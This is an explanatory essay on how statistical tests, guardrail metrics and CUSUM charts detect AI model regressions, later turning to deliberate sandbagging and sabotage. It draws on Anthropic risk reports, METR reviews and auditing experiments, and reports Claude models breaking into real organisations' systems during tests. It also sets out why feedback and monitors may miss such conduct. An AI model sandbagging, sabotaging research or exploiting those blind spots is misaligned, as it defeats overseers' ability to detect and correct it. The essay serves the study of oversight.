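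When a trial finds that a new drug is better, the result also shows that the trial was sensitive enough to detect a difference. *Through the looking glass* notes that noninferiority trials have no such internal check. Some kinds of carelessness make them easier to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring noninferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

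The same can happen with a chatbot when people have two accounts or devices and see both versions. In the thumbs-down example, if a tenth of the answers in each arm came from the other version, a true rise of one point would appear as 0.8 points. With 14,400 ratings per arm, the update would pass about 8% of the time instead of 2.5%.

Users who overlook errors also make the noninferiority test less sensitive, and users who like a harmful change can make it useless. Users preferred OpenAI's sycophantic HH version to its predecessor, so that version would have passed a large enough noninferiority test based on their preferences.

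### Losing quality on purpose

The European Medicines Agency considers a three-arm trial, in which some patients get the new drug, some the old one and some a placebo, scientifically ideal. If the old drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference between treatments. In a product test, the third arm could be a version made worse by a known amount. If user feedback is no worse for that version than for the normal one, a new version's success in the same test is weak evidence that it is not worse.

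A planted loss can also help set the margin. Suppose a developer degrades a model so that reviewers find four more wrong answers per hundred, and the thumbs-down rate rises by one percentage point, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. Suppose also that the developer will accept an update that adds at most one wrong answer per hundred. If the developer uses the cautious, lower end of the interval, as the FDA did for reteplase, the margin should be 0.6/4 = 0.15 percentage points. Showing noninferiority would then require 640,000 ratings per arm. This calculation assumes that the thumbs-down rate rises in proportion to the number of wrong answers. The developer could check that assumption by planting a second loss of a different size.

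The planted errors also need to resemble the errors that the developer fears. *GAUGE* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with simulated users in 12 configurations of known relative quality. The degraded ones scored 0.05 on average, compared with 0.65 for the others. Simply checking whether the agent had finished was a good indicator of quality here, because the planted failures cut tasks short. The same check did poorly on ordinary agents from six providers, because 96.5% of their failures ended normally. Likewise, a developer who plants gibberish learns little about whether users would notice a wrong date or a hidden bug.

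For years, web companies have run experiments that deliberately make their products worse for real users. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, about Microsoft's search engine Bing, defends temporarily degrading the user's experience because of what the company can learn. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) describe slowing a site down to find out how much speed matters, and report that in 2017 each tenth of a second was worth $18 million to Bing. Google's ablations similarly lowered the quality of search results.

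No AI developer appears to have published a test of this kind on live users. Besides *GAUGE*, the *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) planted five kinds of failure, such as broken tool calls and interrupted tasks, in an isolated copy of an AI system. Its monitoring score fell by 6.8 to 18.2 points. Testing on an isolated copy harms nobody, but it tests an automated monitor rather than what users notice.

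Deliberately giving some users a worse model to test whether their feedback reveals the decline raises an ethical concern that depends on the test's design. If users rate 1% of answers, detecting a one-percentage-point rise in the share of ratings that are thumbs-down requires 1.44 million answers from the worse model, about 14,400 of them newly bad. Detecting a five-point rise requires only about 70,000 answers, 3,500 of them newly bad. The test with the larger decline harms fewer people in total, but it doesn't show that feedback could reveal a small decline.

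The European Medicines Agency says a placebo arm may be justified when patients receive it only for a limited time and suffer no lasting harm. By that standard, a developer might deliberately give some users slower or clumsier answers, but not false medical advice. Asking for volunteers would be fairer, though people who know some answers may be degraded will probably check them more carefully than usual. The anger over Fable 5's hidden limits suggests many customers would object to a secret experiment even if it did little damage.

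An older model could serve as the degraded version, because paired tests can measure how much worse it is and users accepted its answers not long ago. Comparing a newer model with it would measure accumulated changes and also show whether the feedback can detect a difference of known size.

### Passing several tests at once

An update can improve one thing and harm another, so a developer needs to test several measures. The music service Spotify does this with a fixed rule, which Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out. Spotify's system recommends a release only if all of these conditions hold:

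- At least one success metric, which the change is meant to improve, is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric, which the change must not harm, is noninferior.
- No metric is significantly worse.
- No check finds a fault in the experiment, such as groups of unexpected sizes.

For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail, to check that people aren't just switching from podcasts to music. For a cheaper AI model, the success metric could be cost, and the guardrails could include thumbs-down ratings, factual accuracy and sycophancy.

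Developers need a stricter threshold when they test many slices for losses, but not when they require an update to pass many guardrails. An update that truly harms podcasts by the full margin can pass the podcast guardrail only by luck, and requiring it to pass others as well can only make its release less likely.

The extra guardrails do reduce power. If each has an 80% chance of passing a harmless update and the results are independent, all five of five guardrails pass only 33% of the time, and all ten of ten only 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct this by designing every test for a power of

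1 − β/(G + 1)

where β is the acceptable chance of missing a good update, here 20%, and G is the number of guardrails. With ten guardrails, each test needs 98.2% power. By the normal approximation, that takes about 2.1 times as many users as 80% power. The correction works however the metrics are related, but it asks for more data than necessary if they tend to rise and fall together.

Most Spotify teams begin with the weaker rule and look only for significant harm, but within a year almost all of them use noninferiority tests. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, notes that failing to find harm under the weaker rule is not evidence that a change is harmless. He thinks the main benefit of noninferiority tests is that teams must decide in advance how much of one metric they would give up to improve another. Guardrails lead Spotify to roll back changes in 42% of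 experiments, though some of those changes were presumably harmless.

Individual teams may be tempted to leave out an inconvenient guardrail. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* explains that the company sets the required guardrails centrally so that no team can skip them. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on Spotify's mobile home screen, and with that many experiments, even tiny losses can add up. If 100 of the changes each reduced a guardrail metric by 0.05%, the total loss would again be 4.9%.

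Spotify's third condition can block some updates whose loss lies within the margin. In the earlier example, an update that lost 0.5% passed a 1% margin 80% of the time when the test had four times the usual data. In a test that large, the loss would also be statistically significant 80% of the time, so Spotify's rule would let through only about 20% of such updates. An update that lost 0.05% would still almost always pass.

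## How quickly can continuous monitoring raise an alarm?

Most of the tests so far are run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But ratings arrive all day, and a developer who has just released an update wants to learn of a problem as soon as the data can show it. Running an ordinary test every morning and stopping at the first significant loss produces far too many false alarms.

### Why repeated looks mislead

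If two versions are identical, the measured difference between them will exceed 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time at any one look. Looking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely, because the difference fluctuates as data accumulates and has to exceed the threshold only once. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials of a useless treatment in which researchers test the results after every 30 patients. After ten looks, 19% of the trials had produced a significant result. This is lower than the 40% chance of at least one significant result in ten separate trials, because each look includes all the earlier data.

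Repeating a test as data arrive makes a false positive more likely. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero and ran an ordinary test after every tenth respondent. By the 2,500th respondent, about 35% of the surveys had given a false positive. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that someone who keeps running an ordinary test forever is certain to get one eventually.

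If the developer commits to ten evenly spaced looks at the data, raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.56 standard errors brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%. Drug trials often use a schedule like this. Such a schedule is harder to keep in a company where many people watch the same dashboard and anyone can ask for another week of data.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence removes the need for a schedule. It is a range that the analyst updates as data arrives, with at least a 95% chance of containing the true value θ at every look:

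P(θ is in the range at every sample size) ≥ 0.95

An ordinary confidence interval has a 95% chance of being right only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence lets the developer check after every rating and stop as soon as the range excludes zero, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, can never go into debt, and bets repeatedly against the claim that two versions are equally good, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would profit on average from fair bets, which is impossible. Reaching $20 at any time is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5% level. The analyst runs a separate series of bets against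 each possible difference between the versions, and the confidence sequence contains the differences for which the gambler has not yet reached $20. In Molitor and colleagues' simulation, an approximate version of this method kept false positives below 5%.

A range that stays valid however often it is checked has to be wider than an ordinary one. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe a formula in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* under which the range extends at least 3.03 standard errors either side of the estimate. They built the method into Adobe's testing service and found that it needs two to three times as much data as an ordinary test for the same power. A developer would therefore need about 29,000 to 43,000 ratings per arm, instead of 14,400, to detect a rise in thumbs-down ratings from 10% to 11%.

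But the test can stop early if the loss is larger than expected. In another simulation by Molitor and colleagues, the true effect was twice the size the researchers had planned for, and the tests used about 35% of the planned sample on average.

Adobe also compared the two methods on 2,089 real experiments. In 15% of them, an ordinary test, checked repeatedly, found a significant difference and the confidence sequence did not. Some of those differences were probably false alarms, but others may have been real effects that the confidence sequence missed because its range is wider.

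### Faulty releases at Netflix

Netflix tries out new versions of its app on a random group of users while a control group keeps the old one. Developers there used to run ordinary statistical tests repeatedly to catch faults early. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated this practice with 100 pairs of identical versions, testing after every new observation. Two common tests gave 57 and 64 false alarms, while their replacement, based on confidence sequences, gave none.

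They also describe two real faults. One made videos slower to start, and the new test detected it after about 65 seconds. After 100 seconds, the estimated increase in the median wait was between 11 and 255 milliseconds. The other stopped videos from playing at all on several types of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's existing method would have taken half an hour or more.

The test compares the whole distribution of waiting times, because a fault that makes a few people wait much longer may leave the average unchanged. It also stops once it can rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer set, so a harmless release doesn't stay in testing forever. The tolerance works much like a noninferiority margin.

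Two successes don't show how many faults the system misses. The speed also depends on the signal. Every attempt to play a video produces a measurement within moments, without anyone having to judge whether it worked. An AI developer could probably detect crashes or slow replies just as fast, but ratings are much scarcer. In the earlier example of a new version that collects 1,000 ratings a day, a fixed test took about a week to detect a one-point rise in thumbs-down, and a confidence sequence would take two to three weeks.

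### CUSUM charts

Once an update has reached everyone, there is usually no control group left, and a fault could begin on any day. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, looks for a change in a single stream of data. The designer chooses two distributions, the normal one (f₀) and a bad one worth detecting (f₁). Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the rule for updating the chart's total W after each observation X:

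Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)))

The logarithm is positive when an observation is more likely under the bad distribution and negative when it is more likely under the normal one. If the total would fall below zero, the chart resets it to zero.

Suppose the normal thumbs-down rate is 10% and the bad rate is 11%. A thumbs-down then adds ln(0.11/0.10), or 0.0953, and a thumbs-up adds ln(0.89/0.90), or −0.0112. Five ratings might change the total like this:

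| Rating | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Up | −0.0112 | 0 (reset) |
| Down | +0.0953 | 0.0953 |
| Up | −0.0112 | 0.0841 |
| Up | −0.0112 | 0.0730 |
| Down | +0.0953 | 0.1683 |

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. While the thumbs-down rate is 10%, each rating lowers the total by 0.00052 on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 11%, each rating adds 0.00054 on average.

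Without the reset, a long good period would hide a later decline. After a million normal ratings, the total would be around −525, and it would take almost another million ratings after the decline just to return to zero.

### False alarms and delay

Even if nothing changes, chance will eventually push the total over any threshold. The designer can only control how rarely this happens. Let A be the average number of observations between false alarms. Halme and Koivunen show that a threshold of ln(A) guarantees an average of at least A. After a real change, the total rises by an average of KL per observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the bad distribution lies from the normal one. The total therefore reaches the threshold after roughly

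expected delay ≈ ln(A)/KL

In the example, KL is 0.11 × ln(0.11/0.10) + 0.89 × ln(0.89/0.90), or 0.00054. If A is one million, ln(A) is 13.8 and the delay is about 25,600 ratings. A service that collects 100,000 ratings a day would get the alarm in about six hours.

This estimate is cautious, because the guarantee is very loose when each rating moves the total so little. By a standard approximation for small steps, a threshold of 13.8 gives a false alarm only about once in 1.9 billion ratings. A threshold of 6.3 is enough to average a million. At 100,000 ratings a day, the two thresholds compare like this:

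| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 10 days | About 2 hours |
| 13.8 | 52 years | About 6 hours |

Waiting four hours longer thus makes false alarms almost 2,000 times rarer, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of A.

The size of the loss matters much more. For small changes, KL is close to δ²/(2σ²), so halving the loss quadruples the delay. With the threshold at 13.8, detecting a rise from 10% to 10.1% takes about 2.5 million ratings, or 25 days. Claude's routing bug lasted 30 days. Under the earlier assumptions, the chart would need about 39 days to detect the bug when it affected 0.8% of requests, but only two or three hours when it affected 16%.

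The designer also has to guess the size of the loss. If the chart is designed to detect a rise to 11% but the rate rises only to 10.5%, each rating barely changes the total on average, and an alarm takes about 180,000 ratings. A chart designed for 10.5% would need about 101,000.

Changing the detection rule wouldn't help much. Halme and Koivunen cite a proof that, for a given A, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay when the observations are independent and both distributions are known. Faster detection therefore needs a more informative signal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same theory to detect when a language model starts making things up as it writes. It estimates that each token after that point supplies about 3.5 units of evidence on the KL scale, which is about 6,500 times as much as a thumbs rating in the example.

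### Harold Shipman and the Bristol heart unit

Medical statisticians have used similar charts to find out how early monitoring could have detected doctors or hospitals with too many deaths. Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, murdered at least 215 of his patients before police arrested him in 1998. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM chart to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. This method would have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group.

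The earlier date is 13 years before the arrest. But *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) notes that nobody collected death rates for individual GPs then, so the alarm was possible only in theory. It would also have come after Shipman had killed more than 60 people. An analysis described in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, would have given a signal only about 18 months before people raised concerns about Shipman.

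The 2003 study also examined heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The test could have raised an alarm there after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, which recorded the results of heart operations. For comparison, the study included a London surgical team that operated on adults, and found no significant departure from the expected death rate.

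A fair chart has to allow for the fact that some doctors treat sicker patients. *Debate*, an article about monitoring surgeons, gives a version of CUSUM that does this. If a patient's expected risk of death is p and the chart looks for an R-fold rise in the odds of death, the scores are

death: ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))

survival: ln(1/(1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68 to the total, while the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds 0.29. An AI developer could similarly use each answer's topic and language to estimate how likely it is to get a thumbs-down.

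Records often leave out factors that affect outcomes, though. Researchers who studied 1,009 GPs for the inquiry into Shipman's crimes found that death rates varied more than 30-fold, even after adjusting for patients' ages. They therefore widened the range of death rates counted as normal on their charts, to allow for patient differences missing from the records.

Suppose, for illustration, that every GP can expect 20 patient deaths a year. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 deaths, so a threshold three standard deviations above the average is about 33 deaths. Only one or two of 1,009 innocent GPs should exceed it. But if unrecorded differences between patients have a standard deviation of six deaths, the total standard deviation is √(20 + 36), or 7.5, and about 37 innocent GPs would exceed the threshold. Raising it to 42 would prevent most of these false alarms,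 but a doctor who murdered ten patients a year would then usually stay below it. Combining several years of deaths makes such a doctor easier to detect, but it also magnifies the effect of any lasting innocent difference, such as having many patients in a nursing home.

The researchers also raised their thresholds to allow for the number of doctors. Even so, *Following Shipman* (2003) reports that 33 of the 1,009 GPs, including Shipman, crossed a threshold meant to detect a rise of two standard deviations. Poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explain most of the others. A stricter version flagged Shipman and 11 other doctors, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so at the same rate the stricter version would flag about 300 innocent doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such charts only for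 deciding where to look more closely.

An AI developer who monitors 1,000 topics separately faces the same problem. To keep the total number of false alarms unchanged, A must be 1,000 times larger for each topic, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of A. By the simple formula, it rises from 25,600 to about 38,400 ratings. Those ratings must all come from the affected topic, and if that topic receives 100 a day, collecting them would take more than a year.

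### When the baseline is wrong

A CUSUM chart can show that ratings have changed but not why. If students return in September and ask harder questions, the thumbs-down rate may rise from 10% to 11% even though the model hasn't changed, and the alarm will come as quickly as if the model had become worse. The developer can allow for the time of year and the mix of users, but only if past data shows how they affect ratings. Several angry ratings from one person can also cause a false alarm, because the chart treats them as independent.

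Keeping a random control group on the old version solves much of this, because a change of season affects both groups. But Lindon and colleagues warn that one of their tests assumes a steady rate of events. That assumption is reasonable for a test that lasts seconds, but usage can change during the longer tests that rarely used devices require. They suggest comparing each group's share of the events instead, which remains valid when overall usage rises or falls.

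The baseline can also be wrong by chance. In 2004 the British government used a single year's figures to set hospitals targets for reducing infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a hospital trust that had 37 cases one year and 23 the next, and the 23 became its baseline. It then had about 40 cases a year for three years and missed its target each time, although that was little worse than before the lucky year.

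Ratings have the same problem. A baseline estimated from 10,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the true rate is 10% but the developer estimates 9.7% and looks for a one-point rise from that estimate, an alarm threshold of 13.8 gives a false alarm about every 25 days instead of every 52 years.

Slow drift causes the opposite error. Suppose the thumbs-down rate starts at 10% and rises by a tenth of a point each month. A chart designed to detect 11% will tend to fall back to zero for about the first five months, until the rate passes 10.5%. If the developer updates the baseline every month, each new baseline includes the latest increase, and the chart may never raise an alarm even though the rate reaches 11.2% after a year.

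If a model was worse from its first day, its ratings may show no change. A developer who estimates the baseline from the first few weeks after release will treat the loss as normal. A chart comparing Shipman only with his earlier years would have had the same flaw, because he had been killing patients since the 1970s. His patients' death rate stood out only in comparison with that of other doctors' patients. Likewise, a chart of Claude Fable 5's ratings alone could not have revealed its hidden limits, which were in place from release.

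## What can feedback show if the model underperforms on purpose?

If a model sandbagged from its release, its users would have no unrestricted version to compare it with, just as users of Claude Fable 5 had none. Its developer would know less than Anthropic did, because Anthropic knew which requests would get weakened responses.

Whether any current model underperforms on purpose is a separate question. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no sign of a viable sabotage attempt by Opus 4.5 or similar earlier models. The more likely people were to notice such an attempt, the more reassuring this is.

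### No honest version to compare with

Let C be the share of tasks that a model could solve if it tried, and u the share that it fails on purpose. Users see only C − u. A test that compares an old model (1) with a new one (2) measures

(C₂ − C₁) − (u₂ − u₁)

Suppose the old model does its best and solves 50% of research tasks of a certain kind, while the new one could solve 70% but solves only 60%. An A/B test would show a gain of ten percentage points, and more data would only make the developer more confident in that figure. If both models fell short by the same amount, the underperformance wouldn't affect the measured difference at all.

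The developer could instead predict how well the model should do from its results on other kinds of work. But some research is harder than it looks, so the prediction will contain an error that doesn't shrink as the model attempts more tasks. If τ is the typical size of that error, and each of n results has variance σ², the minimum detectable effect is

2.80 × √(σ²/n + τ²)

With an expected success rate of 60% and an assumed τ of five points, 100 tasks can reveal a shortfall of about 20 points, and 1,000 tasks can reveal a shortfall of about 15. No number of tasks can reveal a shortfall below 14 points. Monitoring death rates among GPs' patients had the same problem, because unrecorded differences between patients could hide the fact that a GP was murdering them.

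Anthropic says it isn't confident it could detect sandbagging from unusually poor results in one research area, because areas differ so much in difficulty and in the tools they use. It also reports that successive models have improved in similar ways on safety-related and general capability tests. This is mildly reassuring, but the pattern would look much the same if every model had underperformed on the safety tests by a similar amount.

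### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A tendency to underperform in certain circumstances would therefore appear in every copy that met them. This matters most when one copy checks another's work. Suppose that a reviewer misses a flaw with probability a. If the errors of two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, both miss it with probability

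a² + ρa(1 − a)

If each reviewer misses the flaw 10% of the time, two independent reviewers both miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss it 5.5% of the time. With a correlation of 1, they both miss it 10% of the time, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

Anthropic used Claude models to grade and monitor Opus 4.6. It considers collusion between them unlikely, partly because researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in the most important settings and found few serious problems that the graders had missed. But even without colluding, two copies of a model may miss the same problems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* recommends using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their verdicts.

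Shared weights also help the developer, because one unambiguous case of sabotage would be evidence about every copy. Anthropic writes that a handful of such cases could lead it to withdraw a model from important work or modify it heavily. But sandbagging may never produce an unambiguous case, because a buggy script or a wasted experiment looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Work that no customer rates

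If a bug spoils a random 1% of answers, and users normally recognise 30% of bad answers, the developer can estimate the true loss by dividing the loss users recognise by 0.3. This works because the bug is equally likely to spoil easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge answers. A model that underperforms on purpose might mostly spoil answers that are hard to judge. If users recognised only 3% of the spoiled answers, the same calculation would understate the loss tenfold.

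Some work produces no customer ratings. Anthropic uses Claude heavily in its own research, including research on AI safety, and it considers that a model might do this work badly because good results could lead to its own disempowerment. Only the researchers could complain, and they don't know how fast the work would have gone with an honest model. When Anthropic asked its staff how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%, so a moderate loss in one area of research would be hard to see. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

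### How Anthropic weighs the risk

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), the company's first assessment of this kind, concluded that its deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The Opus 4.6 report reached almost the same conclusion and examines eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster. The first is diffuse sandbagging on safety research, which means many small failures, such as buggy code and false conclusions, that together make the research much less effective. Each failure could be simple, but it would take a great many of them to cause a catastrophe.

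Anthropic gives four reasons to think that this won't happen, and rates the strength of each:

| Reason | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Tests suggest that the model has no inclination to sandbag often | Strong |
| People take part in all critical safety research and review it | Weak |
| Users and automated monitors would catch some of it | Weak |
| Training on similar tasks discourages it | Weak |

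Anthropic thinks selective sandbagging is unlikely to make a specific experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long. A one-month project could still take four months.

Anthropic counts ordinary internal use as part of its monitoring. Employees work with Claude constantly and report odd behaviour through a thumbs-down button or in chat channels, especially in the first days after a new model arrives. Anthropic thinks these reports are particularly useful against targeted sabotage of research, where a model takes a few drastic actions that a researcher might see, and it rates monitoring as a moderate protection against that kind of sabotage. But it made only a modest effort to evaluate how reliable the reports are, and it isn't confident that they would cover every important kind of problem. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage, only the usual ways of reporting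 a problem.

Automated monitoring supplemented the employees' reports. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the commands and code edits in Claude Code, along with the preceding actions. It caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but that result doesn't measure how well it would recognise mediocre research. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. After more automatic filtering, a researcher reviewed summaries of the remaining flags and read about 20 transcripts.

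The case against diffuse sandbagging therefore rests mainly on the tests of Opus 4.6's inclinations. METR mostly agreed that this pathway adds little risk, but considered it a significant weakness that the tests were not sensitive enough to provide strong assurance, partly because a model may recognise that a test is artificial. It also recommended expanding monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%.

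### Weeks without a major incident

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its reviews of both versions of the report, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and METR sent its second review to Anthropic for clearance on 4 March, so the model had been in public use for about a month at most.

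A simple formula shows how much such a record can establish. Suppose that each use of a model has a probability p of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when np equals ln(20), or about 3. After n uses without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

p ≤ 3/n

For a million uses, the limit is three incidents per million. But this assumes that somebody notices every incident. If people notice each one with probability s, the limit becomes

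p ≤ 3/(n × s)

| Chance of noticing an incident (s) | Incidents compatible with a clean record of one million uses |
|---|---|
| 100% | Up to 3 |
| 10% | Up to 30 |
| 1% | Up to 300 |
| 0.1% | Up to 3,000 |

Multiplying the limit by n gives the number of incidents that may have gone unnoticed, 3/s. This number doesn't depend on n, so a longer clean record lowers the possible rate of incidents but not the possible number.

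The record also provides less evidence about rarer kinds of work. If only 1,000 of the million uses involved safety research and s is 1%, the limit for that research is 3/(1,000 × 0.01), or 30%. A model could underperform in nearly a third of those uses and still have a clean record.

An evaluator can use the same reasoning to work out how much a clean record should change their mind. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a model sandbags on one use in 1,000, and a 95% chance that it never does. If it does sandbag at that rate, a million uses will include about 1,000 incidents.

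| Chance of noticing an incident | Chance of a clean record if the model sandbags | Suspicion after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 4.5% |

In the first row, the clean record all but clears the model. In the last, it hardly matters.

METR's reasoning is sensible for its purpose, which was to assess the risk of catastrophe in general. If Opus 4.6 had been much more capable or more reckless than the tests suggested, somebody would probably have noticed within a few weeks, since a break-in, for example, has a victim who may complain. But those weeks provide very little evidence about sandbagging on research, where the chance of noticing a single case could be close to zero. Even an accidental fault in Codex lasted 99 days before Fitch reported its cause.

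Anthropic makes a longer-term version of the argument. It thinks that if its earlier models had been pursuing harmful goals, customers and researchers, who had used them very widely, would probably have seen warning signs. It accepts that a model could in principle misbehave for months unnoticed, but considers this very unlikely without earlier, more obvious failures. That is plausible if models change gradually, but METR thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong assurance about the newer one.

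The answer depends on s. A developer can estimate it by planting flaws, as in product tests that deliberately degrade the product. If researchers noticed none of 300 planted flaws in AI-written work, s would probably be below 1%. If they noticed 30, it would probably be between 7% and 14%. The estimate would apply only to flaws similar to the planted ones.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a serious incident from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which had not yet been released. By the end of July, the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' or organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked some transcripts, and that the Opus 4.6 incident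 was a fourth case found among them.

The incident had therefore already happened when Anthropic and METR assessed the model in February and March. METR's statement was still accurate, because it referred to public deployment and the break-in happened during a test. But one reason no incidents were known was that nobody had searched the right transcripts.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. This gives a rough idea of s for the scan. A scan that could find only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, so s is probably above 47%. If s were 47%, about six similar incidents could remain undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because the four cases came from tests built by the same outside company and so were probably alike. The scan also looked first for signs of internet access,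 which careless research may not leave.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses diffuse sandbagging separately from other threats. It argues that catastrophic harm from it is "likely to be mitigated" if the cause is a known fault in the model's goals or behaviour, or an unknown one that appears only in some contexts. It claims only that harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the cause is a severe unknown fault that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, though it considers such faults very unlikely.

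The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also raised its overall rating of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". It mentions another problem that had gone unnoticed, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misaligned models for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk was low, but they credited this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their doubt was about s, the chance that Anthropic would notice a problem if there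 were one. Limited ability is also a temporary reason for confidence, since each new model is likely to be more capable.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed no conclusions during that process.

### Blind tests of detection methods

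Researchers can measure detection by training some models to underperform and asking colleagues to find them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this with five models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. Scores with the password gave the researchers an honest baseline, which they normally lack. On at least one test, each sandbagging model had to score at least ten points higher with the password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant under McNemar's test on 100 questions.

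A second group, which didn't have the password, tried to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours, which it used to read the models' outputs, try different prompts, and run probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly flagged all three benign models, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. The probes were more informative than the outputs but also produced false positives.

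In the second phase, the group had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. This helped the group find the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training more for removing underperformance than for detecting it.

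With so few models, the scores are very uncertain. Tossing a coin for each model would get no more than one right 19% of the time. The first group had also given the models misleading quirks, which made false positives more likely than in an ordinary audit. But the tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work.

Anthropic had more success with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, then tested whether an audit could find them. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent examined these models and two benign ones, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

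On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual conversations almost always picked out the sabotage by the other two, but its average scores and overall summaries did not, because evidence from a few conversations was diluted among thousands, as it is in user ratings. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The saboteurs also did about as well as the benign models on standard capability tests, so those results would not have aroused suspicion.

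The baseline mattered here too, because the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's public release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with that release.

Five correct answers out of five still leave a lot of uncertainty. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would clear two out of two about as often. The experiment also didn't test subtle sandbagging, which is closer to the diffuse kind Anthropic worries about. When another model looked for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some even in the benign models' work.

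### Does training remove underperformance?

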